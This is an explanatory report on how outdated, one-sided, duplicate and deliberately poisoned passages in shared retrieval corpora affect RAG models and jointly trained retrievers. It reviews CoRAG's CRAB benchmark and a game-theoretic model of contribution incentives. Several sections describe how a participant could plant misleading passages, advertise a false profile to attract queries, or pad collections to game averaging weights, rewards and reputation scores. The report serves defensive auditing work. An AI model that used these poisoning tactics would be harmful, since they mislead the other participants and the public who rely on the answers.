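# Poisoned and low-quality documents in shared retrieval corpora: risks in multi-party training, and how to audit and filter

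## How models share a retrieval corpus

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a document collection. The model can use facts that its training didn't cover, and its operator can update those facts by changing the documents instead of retraining the model. Several organisations may use the same collection, such as a group of hospitals searching the same medical literature. Such a collection is a shared corpus, and its participants are the organisations that add documents to it or help train a model on it.

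Any participant can add documents to a shared corpus that are outdated, irrelevant or deliberately false, and every model that searches the corpus may retrieve them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker need not touch the model or the user's prompt, and that planted content can keep affecting answers to new questions long after the attacker has left. Security researchers call a passage planted to mislead models a poisoned passage. Honest participants can also do plenty of harm, for example by adding a hard negative, which is a passage that looks relevant to a question but does not contain its answer.

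### From a question to an answer

Before a RAG system can answer queries, software cuts each document into short passages, turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and stores the vectors in an index. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), which introduced RAG under that name, used a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Commercial systems tend to use longer passages. OpenAI's file-search tool defaults to 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 400 between neighbouring passages. At those settings, nearly every sentence in a long document appears in two passages, so a search has two chances to retrieve it.

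*Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval* (Stripelis, Foley and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system built at the company Flower Labs and shows how it handles the question of whether a dedicated discharge coordinator improves the quality of hospital discharge. A component called the retriever turns the question into a vector too, compares it with the stored vectors and ranks the passages by how well they match. Only the k highest-ranked passages, the top-k, go to the language model, called the reader. The designer chooses k. Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 in training, and OpenAI's tool returns up to 20 by default. In the Flower Labs example, the reader receives eight snippets along with the question and the options yes, no and maybe. One snippet is about coordinated care, but another is about where doctors prefer to work, so even a clean medical corpus can fill some of the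 eight places with text of little use.

Lewis and colleagues put this process into a formula. In slightly simpler notation it reads:

$$p_{\text{RAG}}(y\mid x)\;\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k(R(\cdot\mid x))} R(z\mid x)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N} G(y_i\mid z,\,x,\,y_{1:i-1})$$

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer made of N tokens, and z is a passage. R(z | x) is the weight the retriever gives to passage z for this question. G is the reader, which gives the probability of the next token, y<sub>i</sub>, from the passage, the question and the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities over all N tokens gives the probability of the whole answer if z were the only evidence. The formula then sums these answer probabilities over the top-k passages, weighting each by R(z | x). The result is approximate because it leaves out every passage below rank k.

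In a made-up example, k is 3, the passage weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 with the respective passages. The correct answer's overall probability is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.71. If the first passage is replaced with one that matches the question equally well but supports a different answer, the 0.9 falls to 0.1 and the overall probability drops to 0.31. A bad passage therefore has to rank high and change the reader's prediction. If it ranks below k, it has no effect on that answer.

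Some systems do not literally compute this sum. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) gave one common design the name Fusion-in-Decoder. This design encodes each passage separately with the question and combines the passages only while writing the answer. The Flower Labs system pastes its snippets into the prompt. In both designs, the retriever determines which passages are included, and the reader's processing determines how much each one counts. The reader can also use knowledge from its training. On one standard question set, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

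### Training one model together

Participants can share the model as well as the documents. The usual method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised at Google so that phones could improve a common model without uploading what their owners type. Training goes in rounds. A server sends the current model to the participants, or to a random selection of them. Each one trains its copy on its own private data and sends back the changed model, and the server averages the results:

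$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{n_j}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{\,j}$$

In this formula, w is the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), t is the round, M is the number of participants, and w<sup>j</sup> is the version of the parameters that participant j returns. A participant with n<sub>j</sub> of the n training examples has a weight of n<sub>j</sub>/n in the average, so eight participants with equal amounts of data would each have a weight of one eighth.

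McMahan and colleagues trained two small models to recognise handwritten digits and then averaged them. The average performed badly when the models had started from different random parameters, but it did better on the full data than either model alone when they had started from the same ones. For this reason, federated averaging restarts every participant from the same model each round. The server never sees the data behind the returned models, so it has to take them on trust. McMahan and colleagues explicitly left participants that send corrupted updates outside their study.

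### The CoRAG procedure

*CoRAG* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2025) combines the two techniques by having participants jointly train a retriever and a reader while all searching one shared store of passages. (Several unrelated systems are also called CoRAG.) Its example is a set of competing firms in one industry. Each firm has labelled data on customer behaviour, which is expensive to collect and unwise to share with a rival, and market research and economic analyses, which are comparatively cheap. The firms pool the research and analyses, keep the customer data private, and together train a better model for predicting the market than any of them could train alone.

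All participants start from the same pretrained retriever and reader. These models learned general language skills from a large body of text through tasks whose answers come from the text itself, such as filling in hidden words. Muhamed and colleagues used 350 million passages from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their reader was a small Fusion-in-Decoder model with roughly 220 million parameters.

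Collaborative training then proceeds in rounds. Each participant copies the current retriever and reader and retrieves passages from the common store for each of its private training questions. It then adjusts its copies to produce the known answers more reliably and sends them to be averaged. The experiments ran for ten rounds with eight participants, each with between 16 and 64 labelled questions, and retrieved 40 passages per question.

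The retriever learns which passages are useful from the reader, without passage labels, through a method that *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) calls perplexity distillation. For each retrieved passage z, the training program computes G(y | z, x), the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer y given the query x and that passage alone. The program divides each probability by their sum to get target weights, then adjusts the retriever so that its own passage weights, R(z | x), move closer to them. As a result, passages that helped the reader rank higher in later retrievals.

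To save computation, Muhamed and colleagues adjusted only the part of the retriever that encodes questions and left the passage vectors unchanged. The alternative is to re-encode the whole index periodically. Izacard and colleagues estimate that doing this every 1,000 steps for an index of 37 million documents adds about 30% to the computation needed for training.

In the last phase, answering, each participant uses the finished model to answer questions with passages retrieved from its own store, which may include passages from the shared store and new documents that no other participant has. In the experiments, the training and answering stores had no passages in common, to simulate new documents appearing and shared ones becoming unavailable. Joint training performed better than training alone, although hard negatives among the training passages generally lowered accuracy.

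### Who adds documents, who inspects them and who is harmed

*Beyond Raw Context Transfer* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes federated learning, in which participants train a common model, from federated search, in which a coordinator queries separate collections and merges the results. CoRAG combines federated learning with a single pool of documents. The Flower Labs system does federated search with ready-made models and no joint training. The risk from bad documents depends at least as much on where the documents are kept as on who trains the model, and there are three main arrangements.

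In a pooled store, participants put their documents into one collection. *Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chakraborty, Dahal and Gupta, 2025) describes a medical system that searched a shared corpus of medical literature while patient data stayed private. Any participant can add documents, and any participant with access to the store can read what the others have added. This makes a pooled store the easiest arrangement to inspect, but a reviewer who reads every document still cannot tell which ones will mislead whose training, because a passage is a hard negative only in relation to some question, and the training questions are private. A misleading passage harms everyone who trains on the store or searches it, including whoever added it. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in centrally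 run RAG systems, where the operator can log and monitor everything but a single successful attack reaches every user.

In a federation, each owner keeps its documents and searches them itself. The Flower Labs system had four collections: PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia, medical textbooks and a clinical reference called StatPearls. The server sends each question to all four, each returns its eight best matches, and the server merges them into one list by rank. In *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Client Selection for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shams Saryazd and Gandomi (2026) reused parts of the Flower software with ten simulated owners. They note that when owners have no documents in common, their first-ranked passages all tie, as do their second-ranked ones. With four owners and eight places in the merged list, each owner's top two passages are included however poorly they match the question.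 Peng and colleagues merge by similarity score instead, so passages from different owners compete with one another.

Each owner decides what goes into its own collection, and usually only the owner can inspect it. The coordinator sees at most the few passages that come back. Flower Labs merges them inside protected hardware that hides the text even from the server's operator. In the system of Peng and colleagues, owners send only vectors, so the participant who asked the question never reads the evidence behind the answer. These measures make sense for patient records, but they also remove the most obvious check on a bad document. Palanisamy and colleagues call this condition "partial observability" and describe the typical damage in federations as gradual and hard to attribute. The damage falls mainly on the other participants, whose questions go out to collections they cannot see. Some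 federations save effort by sending each question only to owners whose advertised profile matches it. Shams Saryazd and Gandomi warn that an owner with a misleading profile can then attract questions and return poisoned passages. Federations are still mostly a research design, and Chakraborty and colleagues found 18 primary studies published between 2020 and 2025.

The open web is the third arrangement, and the one most people use, through AI search services such as Perplexity and ChatGPT Search. Nobody has to join anything to add a document. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 22 publishing platforms linked to sources cited by these services in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. Anyone can read the pages, but the services reveal little about how they choose their sources. The publishing platform governs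 what people may post, while the search service picks what to cite. The harm falls on members of the public, who see a finished answer before any of the pages behind it and have no say over the corpus.

### During training and at answer time

In all three arrangements, a bad passage can affect the output at answer time. To do so, it must be in a collection the system is searching, rank in the top k, and influence the reader model. Once someone deletes the passage and updates the index, the system can no longer retrieve it for new answers.

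A bad document can also affect training when participants train a model on what they retrieve. In CoRAG, a bad passage retrieved for one participant's training question changes how that participant's reader uses evidence and how its retriever encodes questions. Averaging then passes part of the change to everyone, including participants who never retrieved the passage. This kind of harm can occur even when participants keep their documents local. In Peng and colleagues' system, document owners jointly train a small component that feeds retrieved vectors to the reader. In the first stage of that training, each owner's weight in the average depends on how many documents it holds, so an owner that pads its collection with junk gets more weight.

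Deleting a passage from the common store after training does not undo what the model has learned from it. Participants in CoRAG search their own stores after training, but the passage may still affect their answers even if none of those stores contains it. To remove its influence, they would have to return to an earlier version of the model or train again without the passage.

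## What low-quality passages do to a jointly trained model

Muhamed and colleagues sort the passages that CoRAG trains on into three classes, separately for each participant:

- A relevant passage bears on the participant's training questions and contains a correct answer.
- A hard negative looks relevant to the participant's retriever but does not contain the correct answer.
- An irrelevant passage is any other passage.

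A passage's class can change with the question. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the birth of Abraham Lincoln's son, Robert Todd Lincoln, in 1843. The sentence is a hard negative for the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" but would be relevant to a question about Robert's birth.

A passage's class can also change with the participant, even when the question stays the same. Suppose hospital A treats a certain pneumonia for five days and hospital B treats it for seven, each for good local reasons, and both add their guidelines to a shared corpus. Both have a training question about how long the treatment lasts. B's guideline is relevant for B but a hard negative for A, because it matches the question almost perfectly and contradicts the answer in A's training data. Neither guideline contains an error, so a fact-checker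 would pass both.

Real hospitals differ in this way. In England, each NHS trust has its own antimicrobial guidelines, and junior doctors have to adapt whenever they rotate, according to *Perspectives of clinical microbiologists on antimicrobial stewardship programmes within NHS trusts*. In *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control* (2019), Naef, Catho and colleagues compared the pneumonia and urinary tract infection guidelines of Switzerland's six largest hospitals and found that the choice of drugs was often similar but other details differed significantly. Retrievers are bad at telling such documents apart. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) reports that among contracts with similar wording, retrievers frequently pick passages from the wrong agreement.

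### Outdated pages, one-sided pages and duplicates

An outdated page is usually a hard negative, since it covers the right subject and gives an answer that used to be correct. But if a participant wrote its training answers before the facts changed, the outdated page counts as relevant and the current page becomes the hard negative. Training then rewards the retriever for retrieving the outdated page.

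Retrieval doesn't filter out old pages by itself. In the tests of *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, the retrievers best at finding current documents were also best at finding outdated ones. Models often follow the outdated documents they are given. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answers had changed. Among the questions each model answered correctly without any document, adding one outdated document turned 30% of the answers wrong for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model, although the prompt did not tell the models to trust the document. GPT-5.5 went wrong on 74 of 83 medical questions that it had answered correctly on its own. Giving the models the relevant dates made little difference, but when the prompt stated explicitly when the old guidance had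 stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases.

A manufacturer's page that is truthful but mentions only a product's strengths fits the classes less well. For a question about battery life, it is relevant. For a question about which product is the most reliable, it is relevant if the training answer is that manufacturer's product and a hard negative if the answer is a rival's, but the page gives no basis for comparing the two products either way. A passage can leave out half of the evidence and still count as relevant because the classes depend on whether it contains the answer.

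A duplicate has the same class as the original, because the definitions apply to one passage at a time, but its effect depends on what else the reader gets. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) gave readers up to five copies of a single document and found almost no change in correctness. In *AdaGATE* (2026), adding redundant passages lowered a basic RAG system's accuracy from 58.5% to 47.5% on questions that need evidence from several documents. The results probably differ because a copy does little harm until it displaces other needed evidence from the top-k. Near-copies can also look like independent confirmation. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a search about one commentator's opinion of a university, where many web pages attributed similar views to him and so appeared to corroborate one another.

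### The CRAB experiment

Muhamed and colleagues built a benchmark called CRAB to measure how the mix of passages affects joint training. Its questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. Eight participants each have 16, 32 or 64 training questions and 450 test questions. The passages come from a copy of Wikipedia cut into 32 million pieces. The retriever is Contriever, and the reader is built on T5-base. Each participant's test store, separate from the training store, contains the relevant passages for its test questions plus 2.5% of Wikipedia.

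The first comparison is between participants who train together and participants who train alone. Scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. In the last column, one trainer has all the participants' questions.

| Training questions per participant | Training alone | Training jointly | All questions in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22.7 | 30.4 | 30.3 |
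| 32 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| 64 | 28.6 | 31.6 | 32.6 |

Joint training helps most when each participant has few questions, and it does about as well as pooling the questions outright. A model of similar size with no retrieval scored below 5 in every setting, so nearly all of the accuracy comes from the passages. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training jointly, because participants who trained together searched all of Wikipedia, while each one who trained alone searched an eighth of it. The gap therefore reflects both more questions and a larger store. Muhamed and colleagues also report the best test score from any checkpoint during training, which slightly inflates all the scores.

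They then varied the training store, with 64 questions per participant:

| Store | Contents | Training alone | Training jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| REL | Relevant passages for everyone's questions, plus 80% of Wikipedia | 28.1 | 33.0 |
| IRR | 80% of Wikipedia without any relevant passages | 25.9 | 30.4 |
| REL-1 | IRR for seven participants; IRR plus everyone's relevant passages for the eighth | 26.6 | 30.9 |
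| SPLIT | For each participant, its own relevant passages plus 10% of Wikipedia | 34.7 | 40.1 |

Removing the relevant passages lowered performance by 2.6 points in joint training, but participants who trained jointly without any relevant passages still outperformed those who trained alone with all of them. These results suggest that a participant can benefit from joint training even when the shared store is fairly poor.

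SPLIT did best by a wide margin. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to the higher concentration of each participant's own relevant passages. The smaller store alone doesn't explain the result, because when they cut the rest of the store to a tenth in a separate test of local training, the score stayed at 31.1. SPLIT also leaves out the relevant passages gathered for the other seven participants, some of which may have acted as hard negatives, but the experiment did not test this.

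### Which passages helped and which hurt

The evidence against hard negatives comes from a further test, in which Muhamed and colleagues built training stores from selected classes of passages:

| Training store | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant | 32.7 |
| Full store, with all three classes | 31.1 |
| Relevant only | 29.1 |
| Relevant and hard negatives | 25.8 |
| Hard negatives and irrelevant | 25.2 |
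| Empty store | 23.8 |

Adding hard negatives to the relevant passages lowered the score by 3.3 points, and adding irrelevant passages raised it by 3.6. The top two rows are a more useful comparison for someone who runs a shared corpus. Removing every hard negative from a full store raised the score by only 1.6 points. The large losses occurred in stores that contained little besides hard negatives, and real corpora are seldom composed that way.

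These differences may also be partly chance. The caption describes the scores as averages over eight participants, with 3,600 test questions in total, but they may come from only one. Of the twelve scores in the full table for this test, eleven are whole multiples of 1/450, which is expected for one participant's 450 questions but would be rare for an average over eight. If the scores do come from one participant, the 3.3-point loss amounts to 15 questions and the 1.6-point gain to 7. Every model in this test also trained alone, so the experiment shows that hard negatives can hurt a model that trains on them, but not how much of the damage would remain after averaging with seven other participants.

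The labels are also a problem. Muhamed and colleagues ranked passages with BM25, a standard formula based on shared words, using each training question together with its answer as the search query. They labelled the top five passages containing the answer as relevant, those ranked 6 to 50 as hard negatives and the rest as irrelevant. They checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand and were satisfied with these cut-offs. But their formal definition requires a hard negative to look relevant to the participant's retriever and to lack the answer. A BM25 rank between 6 and 50 guarantees neither, because the participants used a different retriever, Contriever, and a passage at rank 10 may well contain the answer.

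Mislabelling of this kind is common. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o re-examine the supposed hard negatives in another training set based on Natural Questions, and found that 19,199 of the 58,568 training items had at least one that was relevant. CRAB's hard negatives could be mislabelled more often, because including the answer in the search query ranks passages containing it higher. If some of them are relevant, the experiment probably understates the harm that true hard negatives do.

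The "irrelevant" label is just as loose. The retriever still chose the 40 best matches for each question, so with ranks 6 to 50 removed, it would have retrieved the next-closest passages among millions, many of them loosely on topic. Even the store with only relevant passages gave the reader a mixture, because at most five passages were labeled relevant to any one question and at least 35 of the 40 retrieved had to be ones labeled relevant to other questions. The finding that irrelevant passages help therefore applies mostly to loosely related text, and it gives no reason to pad a corpus with random documents.

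CRAB also leaves out differences between participants and deliberate poisoning, both of which matter in a shared corpus. Its participants all draw their questions from the same source and agree on the answers, so none is in the position of the two hospitals. The passages that did harm were ordinary Wikipedia text that nobody had written or chosen to mislead. The losses in CRAB are therefore what a careless participant might cause, and they are weak evidence of the harm a participant could do by planting passages on purpose.

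### How a passage changes the weights

A hard negative can change how the retriever ranks passages and how the reader uses them. It does not directly teach the model a false fact, because the training target is still the participant's correct answer. Muhamed and colleagues propose an explanation for each change, based on what they call an initial investigation.

In perplexity distillation, the method that CoRAG takes from Izacard and colleagues, a passage's target weight is proportional to the reader's probability of giving the correct answer from that passage alone. Write q for the question's vector, d<sub>k</sub> for the vector of passage k, r<sub>k</sub> for the weight the retriever now gives that passage and p<sub>k</sub> for its target weight. If the score of a passage is the product q·d<sub>k</sub> and the passage vectors stay fixed, as they do in CoRAG, a training step moves the question's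 vector roughly in this direction:

$$\Delta q\;\propto\;\sum_k (p_k-r_k)\,d_k$$

With two passages, this simplifies to (p<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>)(d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>). The step is large when the targets differ clearly from the current weights and the two passages have different vectors.

In a made-up example, the retriever gives two passages a weight of 0.5 each, and the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 when it sees the relevant one. If the other passage is irrelevant, the reader might give the correct answer a probability of 0.05 when it sees that passage. The relevant passage then has a target of 0.91, and the first factor is 0.41. If the other passage is a hard negative, the reader may infer the answer from the surrounding topic and give it a probability of 0.4. The target then falls to 0.56 and the first factor to 0.06, about a seventh as large. The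 second factor shrinks too, because a hard negative has nearly the same vector as the relevant passage. Muhamed and colleagues call this a weak training signal. The signal becomes contradictory when the reader gives the correct answer a higher probability with the hard negative than with the relevant passage, because the training step then moves the question's vector towards the hard negative.

Many retrievers use contrastive training, which explicitly pushes a question's vector away from passages labelled as negatives. Muhamed and colleagues note that CoRAG does not do this. Adding it would help only if the labels were right. *ARHN* (2026) warns that relevant passages mislabelled as negatives also produce conflicting signals in contrastive training, and push questions away from passages that answer them. In a corpus with many owners, a label that is correct for one participant may be wrong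 for another.

Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training with irrelevant passages protects the reader model by keeping its attention spread out. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each part of the input counts towards the next word, and entropy measures how widely those weights are spread. When entropy is very low, the model relies on a few spots in the input, and if one of them is in a misleading passage, the answer follows it. They report no measurements of attention, but cite *The Power of Noise*, a 2024 paper by Cuconasu and colleagues in which adding random passages to the prompt improved answers.

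That support has since weakened. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and got the same result with the original set-up, which cut answers off after 15 tokens and told the model to reply with a code if it found no answer. Llama 3 answered only 14.6% of questions correctly from the right passage alone, against 68.7% with 12 random passages added. The low score was an artefact, since most of the replies were placeholder text. With a clearer prompt and room for 100 tokens, the same model scored 87.0% from the right passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. Four other models also did slightly worse with the random text. Mazuryk and colleagues studied prompts at answer time, so they did not test whether irrelevant passages help in training. But the reader explanation now has little support beyond CRAB's own scores. The retriever explanation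 follows more directly from the training formula.

Averaging then carries part of a passage's effect on one participant's model into the shared model. If only one of eight participants with equal amounts of data retrieves a passage, and the passage shifts that participant's parameters by δ, the shared model moves by δ/8. Participants who neither contributed nor retrieved the passage now have a slightly different retriever, which may find different passages for their questions. If several participants retrieve the same passage and it shifts their parameters in the same direction, the effects on the shared model add up.

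REL-1 comes closest to testing this spread. Only the eighth participant had relevant passages, so any extra benefit to the other seven had to reach them through the shared model. On average, those seven gained 5.0 points from joint training under REL-1 and 4.3 points under IRR. The difference is in the expected direction, but it amounts to about 23 of their 3,150 test questions, too few to rule out chance. The result also concerns good passages. CRAB does not include the reverse experiment, which would give hard negatives to one participant and measure the loss to the others. Later research has mostly addressed other problems. *Federated Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts current federated RAG methods into those that choose which participants to query and those that protect privacy.

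### Larger models and other kinds of training

CRAB's reader is tiny by current standards, so its results might not carry over to larger models. At answer time, at least, the harm from hard negatives does carry over. Amiraz and colleagues measured it with a score for each combination of question, passage and model. They gave the model a passage that lacked the answer and told it to abstain if it could not find one:

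$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{model abstains}\mid q,p)$$

A score near 1 means the model almost always answers anyway. Passages with scores above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points when they appeared next to the right passage. Even the accuracy of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. Passages with scores below 0.2 did much less damage. The same passages tended to distract different models, although the strength of the effect varied. For example, one passage about a Willie Nelson song scored 0.97 for a small Llama model and 0.04 for the largest. The wrong passages that a stronger search pipeline ranked highly were more distracting than those from a weaker one.

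The loss comes partly from how closely the added passages resemble the question, not just from the longer prompt. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), the small model Phi-2 scored 52.5 with only the right passage and 24.5 with 19 hard negatives added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with passages from far down the ranking, while keeping the number and length of passages fixed, raised the score to 30.5. Most of the loss remained, with four hard negatives and the long prompt still in place. A second small model showed no recovery in exact match when the passages were 80 words long instead of 50. In *More Documents, Same Length* (2025), large models improved as random passages took up more of the prompt, but passages that resembled the question without helping to answer it tended to confuse them.

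In law, passages from the right statute can be worse than no documents. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) gave a model random articles from the correct statute. The model cited the right provision 37.7% of the time, compared with 47.0% without any documents.

Models that reason at length before answering are also vulnerable. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on eleven tasks, adding either a random document or a hard negative that a language model had written for the question. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of 2025, fell by 9% with random documents and by 38% with hard negatives. Its score fell from 84 to 33 on one set of questions that require several documents, but barely changed on another retrieval test. The paper also examined attention in a smaller model on arithmetic problems padded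 with irrelevant figures, and found that the model gave much more attention to the padding when it answered wrongly. This fits the idea that misleading text can hold a reader's attention. But random documents lowered the average score of all seven models, so the experiment provides no evidence that adding them protects the reader.

These results all concern finished models. Later evidence on training is mixed, and some of it goes against CRAB. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each, using either ordinary search results or the most distracting passages they could find or generate. Half of the examples in the distracting set also included a relevant passage. On a collection of questions it had not trained on, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.7% after training on the distracting set, compared with 42.1% after training on ordinary search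 results. Most of the improvement came on questions where no passage contained the answer, as if the model had learned to ignore bad evidence and fall back on what it knew. The 8-billion-parameter model also improved on three of the four collections, but did slightly worse when the right passage was present.

The results may disagree partly because the tests differed. A third of Amiraz and colleagues' test cases contained the same kind of highly distracting passages as the training set, so training on them helped. CRAB's test stores held the relevant passages and a small part of Wikipedia, where a reader trained to resist hard negatives would seldom encounter any. If so, hard negatives in a shared training store would do less harm, or even some good, for participants who later search collections full of similar documents.

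The training method also matters. Lee and colleagues trained three models to imitate correct answers on noisy examples, and two of the three got worse in the tests with hard negatives. One 4-billion-parameter model fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Rewarding the same model for correct answers raised its score to 31.5, and an extra reward for picking out the useful information in the noise raised it to 33.4. CoRAG's reader learns by imitation, the method that did worst in these tests. But neither Lee and colleagues nor Amiraz and colleagues trained a retriever, so their results do not test the best-supported explanation for CRAB's losses, which is that hard negatives send the retriever weak and contradictory signals.

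## Why a participant may withhold good documents or supply bad ones

Researchers chose the passages for each store in CRAB, but in a real shared corpus the participants choose, and their interests may differ. Muhamed and colleagues expect that a participant with many relevant passages may withhold them to keep its advantage, while one with few has more to gain from joining. An appendix to their paper models this choice as a game.

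### The participation game

Each participant i holds a set of passages, P<sub>i</sub>. It either contributes the whole set to the shared store (a<sub>i</sub> = 1) or contributes nothing (a<sub>i</sub> = 0). Its payoff is

$$U_i=f_i(P_i\cup P_{\text{shared}})-f_i(P_i)-c_i a_i$$

Here f<sub>i</sub>(P) is the performance of participant i's model when it trains with the passages P, and c<sub>i</sub> is the cost of contributing, such as the staff time needed to clear documents for release. The payoff is therefore the improvement over working alone, minus that cost. Muhamed and colleagues approximate performance by counting passages of each class:

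$$f_i(P)\approx\alpha\cdot\text{relevant}-\beta\cdot\text{hard negatives}+\gamma\cdot\text{irrelevant},\qquad \alpha>\gamma>\beta>0$$

The same passage can add to one participant's total and reduce another's.

Suppose α is 3, γ is 2 and β is 1, and the other participants have contributed 4 relevant passages, 10 hard negatives and 3 irrelevant passages that participant i lacks. The store is worth (3 × 4) − (1 × 10) + (2 × 3) = 8 to participant i. If contributing costs 3, its payoff is 5 if it contributes and 8 if it withholds.

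Withholding wins with any other numbers too. Let S be everything the other participants contribute. A participant that withholds trains on P<sub>i</sub> ∪ S. If it contributes, the store grows to S ∪ P<sub>i</sub>, but the participant could already search its own passages, so it still trains on P<sub>i</sub> ∪ S. The difference between the two payoffs is

$$\big[f_i(P_i\cup S)-f_i(P_i)-c_i\big]-\big[f_i(P_i\cup S)-f_i(P_i)\big]=-c_i$$

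As long as contributing has any downside for the contributor, each participant does better by withholding, whatever the others do. The only Nash equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice) is therefore an empty store, which gives everyone a payoff of zero.

Muhamed and colleagues conclude instead that a participant contributes whenever its gain from the store is at least c<sub>i</sub>. That would be correct if participants who withheld documents could not use the store, because the choice in the example would then be between 5 and 0. But their payoff formula does not exclude those participants. Even with exclusion, an empty store remains an equilibrium, because the first participant to contribute would incur c<sub>i</sub> and find nothing to search.

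The payoff leaves out one reason to contribute and one reason not to. When other participants train on i's documents, averaging passes some of the improvement back to i. This might outweigh a small cost, although the REL-1 experiment found at most a slight benefit from good passages spreading this way. The firms in Muhamed and colleagues' main example are competitors, yet nobody in the game loses when a rival's model improves. Rivalry would give a firm more reason to withhold good documents and some reason to contribute passages that mislead the others, though averaging would also return part of the damage to the saboteur.

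Another problem with the linear approximation is that every irrelevant passage adds γ, no matter how many there already are. In the example, 1,000 pages of random text would raise the store's value from 8 to 2,008. CRAB's results don't support this, since cutting the rest of the store to a tenth left the score unchanged. The assumption that γ exceeds β is also doubtful. CRAB had at most 45 hard negatives for each of its 512 training questions, or about 23,000 in total, and more than 20 million irrelevant passages. The two groups changed the score by similar amounts, so a single hard negative probably matters far more than a single irrelevant passage.

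### Rewards, access and reputation

Muhamed and colleagues suggest adding a reward, tiered access and a reputation score to the payoff. They left testing all three to future work, but the formulas show how a self-interested participant could exploit them.

A participant that contributes would receive the reward

$$r_i=\rho\,\big(|R_i\cap P_i|+\gamma\,|IR_i\cap P_i|\big)\times(\text{number of other contributors})$$

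where R<sub>i</sub> and IR<sub>i</sub> are the passages that are relevant and irrelevant to its own questions, and ρ sets the size of the reward. If the reward exceeds c<sub>i</sub>, withholding no longer pays. But hard negatives do not appear in the formula, so a participant loses nothing by including them. Filler is profitable too. With γ at 2, as above, an irrelevant passage earns twice as much as a relevant one, because relevant passages have a weight of only 1. In a group of eight with ρ at 0.01, a participant would earn 140 by contributing 1,000 pages of filler. Muhamed and colleagues do not specify who would pay, and the total bill more than quadruples when a group of eight grows to sixteen.

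Tiered access would depend on how much a participant contributes compared with the average contributor:

$$\text{access}_i=\min\left(1,\ \frac{|P_i|}{k\cdot\text{average}\,|P_j|}\right)$$

A higher k makes the rule stricter. As defined, P<sub>i</sub> covers all the passages a participant holds, but the stated aim is to reward contributions. If the coordinator counts only contributed passages, a participant that contributes nothing gets no access, an exclusion the game lacked.

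The formula counts passages regardless of their content. Suppose four participants contribute 100 passages each and k is 1, so that all four have full access. If one of them uploads 1,000 passages instead, the average rises to 325 and the other three drop to 31% access. They can regain full access by padding their own contributions to 1,000, but the store is then ten times as large and no more informative.

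The reputation score does penalise hard negatives, and because it divides by the number of passages, padding lowers it:

$$\text{reputation}=\frac{\text{relevant passages}-\beta\times\text{hard negatives}}{\text{all passages}}$$

However, the formula classifies passages using the contributor's own questions. A manufacturer whose questions are all about its own products could earn a perfect score for its brochures. Hospital B would get credit for its seven-day pneumonia guideline even though it is a hard negative for hospital A. Since the questions are private, a participant could also write questions to suit its documents, and nobody could check.

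The result would change considerably if it were based on everyone else's questions instead of the contributor's own. A participant with 100 passages, of which 80 are relevant to its own questions and none are hard negatives, has a reputation of 0.8. If, on average, 5 of those passages are relevant to another participant's questions and 40 are hard negatives, its score on those questions is −0.35 with β at 1.

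### Free riding and invented data

Free riding, or using what others provide without contributing, is also a problem when participants share only a model. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, study participants who choose how much data to produce. Each new item costs the same but improves the model less than the one before, so a participant working alone stops when the next item would cost more than it is worth. In one example, a participant whose items cost eight times as much as another's stops after producing a quarter as many.

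Suppose two such participants would produce 400 and 100 items on their own. If both receive a model trained on all the data, the one with lower costs still produces 400, but the other produces none, because 400 is already more than it would have paid for. The total falls from 500 items to 400. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that in larger groups, too, only the participant with the lowest cost contributes.

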